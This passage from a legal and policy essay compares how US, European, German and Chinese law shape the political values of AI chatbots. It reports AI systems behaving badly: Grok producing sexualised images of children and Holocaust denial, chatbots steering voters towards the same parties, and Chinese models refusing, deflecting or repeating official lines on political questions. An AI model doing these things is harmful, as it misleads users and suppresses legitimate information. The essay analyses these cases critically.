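Some critics think antiracism already passes such a test. The linguist John McWhorter argues in *Woke Racism* (2021) that one strand of it really is a religion, with a clergy and a version of original sin. If a court agreed, the reversed rule, which makes models affirm that systemic racism exists, might be an establishment of religion. Executive Order 14319 would be at least as vulnerable, because it names DEI as a dogma and makes contracts depend on avoiding it, and under *Larson*, the government may not single out one faith for worse treatment.

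### The argument for a rule against political establishment

Other writers accept that secular doctrines are not religions but think the government should not establish them either. They most often cite *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943). West Virginia had expelled children of Jehovah's Witnesses for refusing to salute the flag. The Supreme Court ruled for the families on free-speech grounds, so its reasoning also protects people whose objections are secular. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that no official may "prescribe what shall be orthodox" in politics, religion or other matters of opinion, or make people declare that they believe it.

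Read literally, the sentence contains two prohibitions because of the word "or", and an official could violate it by declaring an orthodoxy that nobody has to profess. That reading would cover version A. But West Virginia had forced children to salute, so the Court did not need to rule on official opinions without compulsion. Similarly, the Fifth Circuit notes that the remedy in *Barnette* let pupils refuse the salute but let the schools keep their flags. An agency's own chatbot is like the flag, while version C is closer to the salute because it would force every developer to make its product give the official answer.

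Collins and Zick, in *Zick on executive orders and official orthodoxies*, apply Jackson's words to orders on race, gender and patriotism that President Trump issued in early 2025. Timothy Zick, a law professor, thinks the orders are meant to replace disfavoured ideas with official ones. He accepts that governments may express their own views on these subjects and try to persuade people that they are true, but he objects to using funding, investigations and penalties to make others agree. This is a strong objection to version B, which uses a contract to affect a company's public product, but it does not apply to version A.

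A rule that reached version A would have to limit persuasion as well as coercion. In *The First Amendment's Implied Political Establishment Clause* (1979), Robert Kamenshine argued that the amendment already implies such a rule. His main concern was self-government, because officials who can spend public money promoting their politics can help themselves stay in power.

Micah Schwartzman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, treats this as a question of fairness in *What If Religion Is Not Special?* (2012). He argues that several reasons people give for keeping the state out of religion also apply to some secular doctrines. Those reasons are that faith is a matter of conscience, that religious disputes divide a country, and that an official creed turns dissenters into outsiders. But an atheist's ethics can also be a matter of conscience, and arguments about race can divide people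 as bitterly as religious ones. If so, it seems unfair to let an agency's chatbot tell people which theory of justice is correct but not which church is.

This complaint matters in practice because, under *Mahmoud*, if two families object equally strongly to what a school chatbot teaches about gender, only the family with a religious reason can opt out. But the constitutional text mentions only religion. Anyone persuaded by Schwartzman has to read "religion" very broadly or accept that the Constitution is unfair on this point.

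Nelson Tebbe of Cornell defends a narrower rule in *Government Nonendorsement* (2013). He argues that parts of the Constitution other than the ban on establishing religion also forbid official messages that deny some people full and equal citizenship. The common view is that the Constitution restricts only endorsements of religion. Under Tebbe's rule, a town would clearly violate the Constitution by putting up a sign calling itself a white community, even if it never treated anyone differently. The government could still take most positions, including that smoking is bad and democracy is good.

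An agency chatbot that called one race inferior would violate Tebbe's rule. The hypothetical clause on systemic racism is much harder to classify. Some black citizens might say that it makes their government deny what has happened to them, while some white citizens might say that the reversed clause is an accusation that they benefit from injustice. A judge would need a view about racism to decide which complaint involved a loss of equal standing.

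### Why governments have to take sides

The usual reply is that a government can avoid taking positions on theology but not on politics. A housing department needs no opinion on the Trinity, but it cannot enforce the law on mortgage discrimination without a view of what discrimination is and how it happens. If the department's chatbot explains this to a rejected applicant, it will take a position that somebody considers ideological. Justice Scalia wrote in *Finley*, the arts-funding case, that favouring and disfavouring points of view is "the very business of government". Voters can replace officials whose views they dislike.

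This reply defeats a general ban on official political opinions. It is weaker against a ban on opinions that an agency does not need. The housing department may need a view about systemic racism, but the weather service does not, and neither has any reason to rank presidents on antisemitism. However, a rule based on need would make courts decide what every agency's work requires, and officials can usually find some connection between an opinion and their agency's work.

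Courts would also have to decide which statements are ideology and which are facts. The same difficulty arises under Executive Order 14319, which resembles a rule against political establishment. The order bans encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" in the models that agencies buy. If officials applied this ban evenly, it would keep the government from using chatbots to promote its own politics. Someone who agrees with Kamenshine should therefore support the ban but object that the order names only DEI as a dogma. The executive branch wrote the rule for itself and can change it, but judges would have to enforce a constitutional version against every administration.

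A constitutional version could also bring many lawsuits. In the Texas case, the majority let the families sue because their children had to sit in the classrooms with the posters. Judge Andrew Oldham, who voted to uphold the law, doubted that even these families could sue, writing that people cannot sue merely because something offends them. Someone who reads a disagreeable answer on an agency's website has suffered little more than offence. If that were enough, almost any official statement on a disputed subject could be challenged in court.

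The case for a limit is strongest in elections, because voters cannot easily correct a government that uses public money to win their votes. In *Stanson v. Mott* (1976), a California parks official had spent state funds promoting a bond measure before the vote. The state's supreme court held that an agency may give voters fair information but may not campaign without clear legal authority, and it warned that such authority would raise serious constitutional questions. Under a similar rule, an agency's chatbot could explain a ballot measure but could not tell people how to vote on it. The Hatch Act of 1939 already bars most federal employees from campaigning while on duty, and the officials who write a chatbot's instructions are employees even though the chatbot is not.

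## What do European rules require, and are they bound by neutrality?

European law gives governments more power over private companies' models than US law does, but in some countries it leaves them less freedom to put political opinions into their own chatbots. The rules come from two separate organisations. The European Union, with 27 member states, regulates AI companies. The Council of Europe, with 46, oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, and its court in Strasbourg hears complaints that a state has violated the Convention.

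### What the AI Act asks of developers

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. It covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, even from outside the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. According to the European Commission's *Article 1*, the Act aims in part to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". Those are values, but a statement of purpose places no duty on a developer. No article of the Act specifies what a model must say about immigration, race or religion.

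Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that openly argues for a wealth tax uses no such technique, but one that pretends to be a lonely man's friend to get his savings for a political party would probably break the rule. The ban concerns the method of persuasion, so it applies regardless of which party benefits.

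The EU amended the Act in July 2026, partly because people had used chatbots to undress strangers in photographs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider also violates the ban if such images are a foreseeable result and it has not taken reasonable precautions. The regulation's examples of precautions include cleaning the training data and "refusal training", so EU law now directly addresses post-training. But the ban covers these images, not moral or political judgments, and a model may still discuss pornography or the ban itself.

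Under Article 55, developers of the most capable models must also test them, and assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the Act defines to include harm to fundamental rights or to "society as a whole". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Developers who follow it must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. To examine it, a developer has to find out how well its model can persuade and deceive people, rather than which opinions it expresses.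 The first draft also listed large-scale discrimination, but the final version does not require every developer to examine it.

The Code comes closest to a value requirement in an appendix on the traits that can make a model dangerous. These include discriminatory bias and "misalignment with human values", such as disregard for fundamental rights. Developers have to consider these traits when they look for risks, but the appendix doesn't define which values are right. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

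The 2026 amendments changed some deadlines and left others alone:

| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 5, new bans | Intimate images without consent; child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Systemic risks of the most capable models | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
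| AI Act, Annex III | High-risk uses, including hiring and systems meant to influence votes | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Systemic risks of very large online services | January 2027 for ChatGPT |

Developers also have to mark AI-generated text, images and sound in a machine-readable form. The mark identifies the content as AI-generated but does not show whether it is biased. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

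### Grok, ChatGPT and civic discourse

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is an older law about online platforms and search engines. Under Article 34, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks they create, and under Article 35 they must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The listed risks include illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, and negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

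The Digital Services Act does not mention chatbots, so the Commission has had to find other ways to apply it to them. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, because ChatGPT can search the web to answer questions. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that this was the first such designation of an AI chatbot. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, including those on elections.

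On 26 January 2026, after users had got Grok to produce sexualised images of women and children, the Commission opened a DSA investigation into X, the social network Grok is built into. Heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reports that the Commission had no direct power over Grok as an AI system at the time. The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether X sent it a risk report before adding Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

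In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) treats the investigation as still open on 3 December. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item", although Grok later generated at least 23,000 such images. Vergnolle concludes that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system, though X could argue that it is a separate service.

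Other DSA cases follow the same pattern. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes the Commission's provisional finding in November 2026 that TikTok had not properly assessed how its feed leads users into long runs of videos about sadness or body image. In December the Commission made similar findings against Meta over fraudulent advertisements. In each case it objected to a poor assessment and weak countermeasures, and did not say which lawful opinions people should see.

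Politis' *'X' Rated* reports that Grok also generated Holocaust denial in November 2025, and that the Commission had sent X a request for information and was still analysing the reply in January. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, Germany and several other EU countries. A developer that trains its model not to deny the Holocaust there is therefore obeying a real value requirement, but one that comes from national criminal law. The DSA adds a duty to manage the risk of content that is already illegal.

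Civic discourse is harder, because the speech that might damage it is mostly legal. In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots before a national election and found that they recommended the same two parties in more than half of its trials, largely regardless of what the imaginary voter wanted. If ChatGPT did this in 2027, OpenAI would have to assess the lean as a risk to an election and act to reduce it, even if it was unintentional. The EU rule would thus cover accidental leans that Executive Order 14319 does not.

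OpenAI could choose how to respond, for example by retraining the model, sending voters to an independent voting guide, or no longer giving advice on how to vote. But the Commission can reject a measure as ineffective, and then it has to say what counts as healthy civic discourse. That is fairly easy when a chatbot ignores what a voter has asked for. If the complaint were that a chatbot is too sympathetic to opponents of immigration, the duty to reduce risk would in effect have become a value requirement. The Commission is not publicly known to have made such a complaint.

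### Does Europe export its values?

US officials have objected to European rules on online content. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticised those rules and said that AI must stay free of ideological bias. That August, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned more than a dozen technology companies that censoring American customers to satisfy foreign governments might deceive those customers. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the Justice Department asked in September 2026 to support X in the EU's General Court, where the company is challenging a €120 million fine.

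The critics have a case in principle. The AI Act should apply "in accordance with the values of the Union", as DATUREX's *Recital 2* quotes it, and Regulation 2026/1744 describes the practices banned by Article 5 as contradicting "certain Union values". The EU's founding treaty lists equality, tolerance, solidarity and non-discrimination among those values. Almost everyone accepts the words, but Americans and Europeans disagree about whether tolerance justifies punishing hate speech, and Europeans disagree among themselves about what equality requires. A company facing a fine of 6% of turnover has a reason to train its model to answer cautiously on these subjects. If it sells one model everywhere, Americans will get the cautious answers too.

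The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens and that the Commission enforces them objectively. Having that right does not answer the complaint, because a government can act within its rights and still impose a disputed value. A better answer is that the DSA leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws and lists freedom of expression among the rights that a company must consider when assessing risks. A company that made its chatbot refuse every political question could be creating a risk to that freedom.

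The enforcement record also supports the Commission. The fine against X was partly for its blue checkmarks, which regulators considered deceptive, and had nothing to do with political opinions. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission has since accepted X's proposals to correct the violations. The critics are right that the European rules rest on moral choices, but so far their criticism fits what the DSA could become more than what the Commission has done with it. EU law mostly gives developers duties about process and risk, and the duty on civic discourse is the most likely to turn into a value requirement.

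### When may a European state require balance?

Article 10 of the European Convention protects freedom of expression, for companies as well as people. EU law contains the same right in Article 11 of the Charter. But Article 10 expressly permits restrictions if the state shows that they have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim such as protecting the rights of others, and are "necessary in a democratic society", which includes being proportionate. Unlike US courts, the Strasbourg court does not generally presume that laws restricting speech because of its content are invalid, although it leaves states little room to restrict political speech.

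*NIT S.R.L. v. Republic of Moldova* (2022) shows how different the results can be. NIT was a private television channel with national coverage that favoured Moldova's Communist Party. The law required broadcasters to present political parties in a balanced way, and the regulator punished NIT eleven times in three years for breaking this rule. In 2012 the regulator monitored five days of NIT's news. Coverage of the Communists was positive or neutral, while coverage of the governing alliance was mostly negative. NIT called the alliance's leaders "criminals" and "bandits" and gave them no chance to reply. The regulator revoked the channel's licence.

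The Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, found no violation of Article 10. It treated the case as a conflict between two free-speech interests, an editor's freedom and the public's interest in hearing a range of views. The Convention prescribes no single way of reconciling them. Of 34 states the court surveyed, nearly all required political pluralism from public broadcasters, and 20 required it from private ones too. States therefore have wide discretion in this field, though less when a penalty is severe. NIT objected that viewers could watch four other national channels, but this did not change the outcome.

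Much of the reasoning in *NIT* does not carry over to chatbots, though a government that wanted them to be balanced would certainly cite the case. Moldova had very few television frequencies at the time, and Article 10 specifically lets states license broadcasters. Regulators had applied the rule only to news bulletins, and a channel could satisfy it by letting people respond to criticism. The court also gave particular weight to NIT's ability to continue on its website and YouTube. A law that covered every chatbot would leave a partisan developer no similar outlet. Some of the judges thought the ruling was already out of date for television, writing in a joint dissent (on Lexploria) that it reads as if it were "oblivious to the epochal changes" of the past twenty years.

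*NIT* offers even less support for version C of the hypothetical rule, which singles out one claim about systemic racism rather than requiring a range of views. In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), the Grand Chamber held that Switzerland violated Article 10 by convicting a Turkish politician who had called the Armenian genocide an "international lie". The court has repeatedly let states punish Holocaust denial, because of Europe's history and the link between such denial and antisemitism. Version C's defenders would have to show that a chatbot's opinion on systemic racism causes comparable harm, which seems very unlikely.

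Governments that run their own media have a stricter duty. A Council of Europe digest of the court's decisions quotes *Manole and Others v. Moldova* (2009), which held that a state need not create a public broadcaster, but that if it does, the law must guarantee a pluralistic service. By analogy, a country that funded a chatbot for its citizens might have to keep it from becoming a government mouthpiece. The analogy is weaker where people can easily use other chatbots, because the court was especially concerned about countries where the state broadcaster was dominant.

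### Chatbots in state schools

European law requires neutrality in schools. Under Article 2 of the Convention's first protocol, a state must respect parents' "religious and philosophical convictions" when it teaches their children. In *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark* (1976), Christian parents objected to compulsory sex education. The court ruled against them because the lessons gave information without urging any particular sexual behaviour. But it held that a state must convey knowledge in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner" and may not try to indoctrinate pupils.

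Norway failed this test in *Folgerø and Others v. Norway* (2007). Humanist parents wanted their children excused from a course on Christianity, religion and philosophy. The court held, by nine votes to eight, that Norway should have granted a full exemption. The course gave Christianity much more weight than other religions and philosophies, and the partial exemption was hard to use and could make parents reveal their own beliefs.

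Italy won *Lautsi and Others v. Italy* (2011), in which a mother objected to crucifixes in classrooms. The Grand Chamber called a crucifix an essentially passive symbol and said its influence was not comparable to that of teaching. A school chatbot is closer to a teacher than to a crucifix. If a chatbot in an Italian school gave the answer that the Hindu girl received in the Texas example, Italy could not use *Lautsi* to defend that answer, and *Kjeldsen* would count against it.

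The European rule also protects non-religious convictions. In *Campbell and Cosans v. United Kingdom* (1982), the court accepted two Scottish mothers' objection to corporal punishment as a philosophical conviction. A conviction has to be serious, coherent and important, so a preference for one party's tax policy probably would not qualify, but a considered view about race and justice might. Parents with such a view could at least argue that a chatbot indoctrinates their children by presenting one side of the debate as settled. Under *Mahmoud*, American parents can make that argument only if their objection is religious.

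### The German rule on official statements

Outside schools, the Convention does not stop governments from expressing political opinions, but some countries' constitutions limit this. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has developed an unusually strict rule that ministers may not use the authority or resources of their office against a party. The constitution guarantees parties an equal chance to compete, and the court reasons that ministers would distort that competition by using their office this way.

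In November 2015 Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing populist party, announced a demonstration with the slogan "Red card for Merkel". The education minister, Johanna Wanka, replied in a press release on her ministry's website that the AfD, not the chancellor, deserved the red card. The court ruled in 2018 that she had violated the AfD's rights. The government may explain its policies and correct false claims about them, but a ministry may not respond to a party's attack by attacking the party in return.

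In 2020 the court applied the rule to an interview in which the interior minister, Horst Seehofer, had harshly criticised the AfD. It held that the interview was lawful, because a minister is also a politician, but that publishing it on the ministry's website was unlawful. Two years later the court ruled against Angela Merkel by five votes to three. On an official visit to South Africa, she had called the election of a liberal as Thuringia's state premier with the AfD's votes "unforgivable" and said that it must be reversed. The government then published her remarks on its websites.

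Suppose Germany's federal labour ministry puts a chatbot on its website and writes a system prompt that sets how it answers political questions. The ministry can instruct the chatbot to explain the minimum wage and give the government's reasons for it, since German governments may inform the public about their work. If a user repeats an opposition party's false figure, the chatbot can correct it. But the ministry may not tell the chatbot to describe that party as a danger to workers, or to recommend the governing parties when a user asks how to vote. The ministry would have to be more careful before an election, because the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1977 that official publicity must not turn into campaigning.

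The ministry might also be able to apply version A of the hypothetical rule to its chatbot. The parties disagree about racism, but a ministry does not have to avoid every subject on which they disagree, such as the minimum wage. Another German rule requires official statements to be objective. In 2015 the mayor of Düsseldorf had the lights on public buildings switched off to protest against an anti-Islam march and asked residents to do the same. The Federal Administrative Court ruled in 2017 that he had acted unlawfully, because officials may join a public debate with arguments but may not try to steer it in this way. A chatbot would probably pass this test if it set out the evidence and the government's interpretation of it, but it might not if it scolded users for disagreeing.

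Wanka and Merkel chose their own words, but a ministry does not choose each sentence its chatbot produces. If a user asks the labour ministry's chatbot whether the AfD is dangerous, it may produce a statement much like Wanka's press release without being instructed to. The ministry could say that it never approved the statement, but the Seehofer ruling depended on the use of an official website, and the chatbot is on one. The safest course would be to make the chatbot decline to rate political parties and to test it with such questions before every election.

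The duty falls on the ministry, so the AfD could not use it against the company that built the model. A party can ask the Constitutional Court to rule that a federal minister has violated its rights, but an ordinary user who dislikes an answer cannot. In the United States, by contrast, an agency could probably even instruct its chatbot to attack the opposition party without violating the First Amendment, though laws such as the Hatch Act might stop officials from doing so.

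## What do China's rules require of a model's values?

Anyone who offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China must make it uphold the ruling Communist Party's official values, and most providers must satisfy the internet regulator that it does before they release it. Chinese law puts this main duty on companies, whereas in Germany the duty to stay out of party politics falls on the ministry that runs a chatbot, not on the company that built it.

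Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, requires providers and users to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values", in AGORA's translation. The Party adopted these twelve values in 2012: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. Some of them, such as friendship, are uncontroversial, and the list alone would give an engineer little guidance.

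The bans in the same article are more specific. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes its ban on content "inciting subversion of national sovereignty or the overturn of the socialist system". Article 4 also prohibits harming the nation's image and undermining national unity or social stability. True and peaceful criticism of the government can harm the nation's image, so a US court would call that ban viewpoint discrimination. Other duties in Article 4, such as preventing discrimination and respecting privacy, resemble rules in the EU and Colorado.

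The Measures do not cover companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use a model without offering it to the mainland public. Under Article 17, services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Almost any general chatbot fits that description. According to Pan and Xu, 238 services completed the filing in 2024.

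### Turning the values into a test

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, explains how a company can check its model before filing. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard.

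The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, labeled violations of the core socialist values, has eight entries, including subversion, separatism, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography and "false and harmful information". The second covers nine kinds of discrimination, including those based on ethnicity, belief, gender and age. The other three cover commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

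The company writes three banks of test questions and updates them at least monthly:

| What the company tests | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for human checkers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers clean in each sample |
| Whether the model refuses what it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
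| Whether it answers what it should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% figure is in the standard's main text. The two refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference", and the catalogue entry *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) classes the whole standard as "recommended". But the introduction says the standard is meant to support filing, so a company that ignored the figures would be taking a risk.

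The approach predates the standard. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* describes a February 2024 technical document that already named more than 30 risks. CSET's translation of that document has sections on a keyword library, a bank of test questions and a bank of questions the model should refuse.

### An invented filing

Suppose a company in Hangzhou called Lanhe wants to release a text chatbot in Chinese and English. It first samples a popular web forum for training data and finds that 7% of the posts contain "illegal and unhealthy" information, which means anything in the first four groups of risks. The limit is 5%, so Lanhe has to leave out the whole forum, including the posts that contain no such information.

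After training, Lanhe draws 1,000 questions from its content bank for its staff to check and another 1,000 for its software. The staff find 934 clean answers and the software finds 912. Both results are above 900, so the model passes.

It then fails the next test because it refuses only 279 of the 300 questions that it should refuse (93%), and the minimum is 285. Lanhe fine-tunes it on more examples of refusals. The model now refuses 291 of them, but it also refuses 24 of the 300 questions that it should answer (8%), including one about when the Cultural Revolution began. The limit is 15.

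Lanhe therefore writes acceptable answers to such questions and trains the model on them. In the third round, the model refuses 288 of the first set (96%) and 12 of the second (4%), so Lanhe can file.

In the last round, the questions that a general model should answer must include at least 20 each on China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs". To meet the standard, a company therefore has to train its chatbot to discuss these subjects without producing any of the 31 risks, rather than make it avoid politics.

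The content test is less strict than it appears because it averages results across all the risks. The eight political risks need at least 50 questions each, so they could make up just 400 questions in a bank of 2,000. A model that failed half of those 400 and passed everything else would still score about 90%. The refusal test would probably catch such a model. The CAC also does not rely on companies' own tests. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment account of specialised CAC teams that audited models' answers to politically sensitive questions.

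The standard also applies after release. A provider must monitor what users type and warn them that it will suspend service to anyone who repeatedly enters illegal or unhealthy information. CSET questions how far officials can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. Still, the CAC ran a campaign against AI abuses from April to July 2025, and reported that BaiChuan had dropped questionable data sources and that the security company 360 had improved its blocking of politically sensitive content.

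### Companion chatbots

In April 2026 the CAC and four other departments issued separate rules for AI services that offer sustained emotional interaction, as Jiang (2026) reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*. The rules took effect on 15 July. They are translated in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), and cover virtual friends and partners but not customer service, work assistants or ordinary question-answering.

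Much of the text is about protecting users. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, flatter users excessively or manipulate them emotionally. But Article 8 also bans content that "runs counter to the core socialist values" or spreads "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own. Under Article 11, training data must also conform to the core socialist values. If a man talks privately to a virtual girlfriend about his grandfather's experience of the famine of 1959 to 1961, the provider is responsible for the model's replies.

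### How the models answer political questions

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The questions covered events and people that the government was known to have censored, along with some milder topics. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

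The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when the researchers left out the refusals. The difference in accuracy was less consistent. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

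Counting only refusals can miss many deflections, such as answers that direct the user to official channels without openly refusing. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a study of four Chinese models, counted both and found that deflections made up 23% of the answers to political requests in Chinese and 2% in English.

The US government has run its own tests through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that three DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Party narratives as four American models did. The announcement omits the underlying rates, so it does not show how common such answers were. CAISI has an interest in the result, since the announcement quotes the commerce secretary on the dangers of "relying on foreign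 AI". But according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models locally instead of using the developers' services, so the slant it found was in the models themselves and not in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

In a later test with more questions, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model, from Beijing's Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI warns against comparing these scores with the earlier ones. Neither NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) nor its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a score for political content, so these reports can't be used to follow the trend.

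Other testers found that switching languages made little difference. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, tested with over 100 prompts, gave almost the same refusals and official lines in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. Different models and questions may explain why this result differs from CAISI's.

The official line also appears in answers about other countries. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* found that when users asked about sensitive topics there, such as the treatment of minorities, Kimi switched to Party messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. The Interim Measures don't require this of a service for foreigners. But when a developer releases the same model everywhere, foreigners get the model it trained to satisfy the Chinese regulator, much as a US vendor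 might sell the public a model it had altered for an agency. The effects of that training may be hard for customers to remove. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance.

### Regulation or training data?

A Chinese model might give the official line because its developer trained it to satisfy the CAC, or because it learned from a web that the government has censored for decades. Waight and colleagues showed that, even without any rule about AI, state media in the training data can make a model more favourable to China's leaders.

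Pan and Xu tried to separate these causes. They reasoned that if the training text were the only cause, a model would refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. The models refused more in Chinese, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. However, a model can apply what it learned in one language to another, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training text.

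The study also compared the Chinese and American models on 30 less sensitive topics, where they differed much less. This makes it unlikely that the Chinese models are simply weaker or more cautious in general. It does less to rule out training data as the cause of the larger differences on sensitive topics, because the censored web lacks material on those same topics.

The tested version of ChatGLM came out before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. The rules may explain the difference, but ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain it.

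Two versions of one model make a better comparison. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and an update, R1-0528, that May. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap showing that the update was the most strictly controlled model DeepSeek had released. DeepSeek built both versions on the same base model, so the change probably came from post-training rather than from the text used in the first stage of training. The CAC's campaign was under way at the time, though nobody has shown that it caused the change.

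The type of answer is also evidence of its cause. A model that has never read about a dissident might invent something, as the one asked about Liu Xiaobo may have done, but a stock apology usually comes from post-training. Refusals still need checking, since *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that some answers were counted as refusals only because the model did not recognise the politician's name.

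Regulation probably explains much of the refusing, but no study can measure how much. Pan and Xu caution that their work does not establish cause. The two explanations also overlap, because the standard regulates the training data. When Lanhe leaves the forum out of its training data, its model will have less information about what people discussed there, and a researcher who tests the model later will see only that the information is missing.

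### Why no court reviews the rules

A Chinese developer has no equivalent of *Moody* to cite. Article 35 of China's constitution gives citizens freedom of speech, but Article 51 bars them from using their freedoms to harm the interests of the state or society. Article 1 makes the Party's leadership the defining feature of Chinese socialism, and Article 24 commits the state to promoting the core socialist values. The constitution therefore provides no basis for arguing that the state should be neutral between political doctrines.

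A judge also could not enforce Article 35 against the Interim Measures. The power to interpret the constitution belongs to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, and the Supreme People's Court told judges in 2016 not to base judgments on the constitution. A company that the CAC punishes can sue on the grounds that officials misapplied the Measures or ignored the proper procedure, but it cannot ask the court to strike down the Measures for suppressing opinions.

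### How Chinese officials and scholars justify the rules

Officials present the rules as a balance between development and security. Article 3 of the Interim Measures gives both equal weight and promises "tolerant and cautious" supervision. The exemption for models not offered to the public fits this aim because it lets companies experiment. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) lists similar aims for the companion rules: healthy development, national security, the public interest and citizens' rights.

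Xin Yanyan (2026), a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, offers a fuller defence in *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value Embedding and Procedural Defence"), which compares the draft companion rules with laws in New York and California. Xin argues that the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and users as rational individuals who can look after themselves, so the state intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. In Xin's view, the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable members of families and communities, and requires developers to build values into the product from the start. Xin points out that California's legislature dropped a clause against addictive design after the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed it, and that *Moody* makes such clauses harder to pass.

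This is a serious argument about companion chatbots, because a lonely teenager is poorly placed to bargain with a program that a company designed to keep him talking. But it doesn't justify the political bans in the same rules. The teenager's vulnerability is a reason to stop the chatbot from manipulating him on any subject, but not to stop it from giving an unofficial account of the famine.

### How good is the comparison with the United States?

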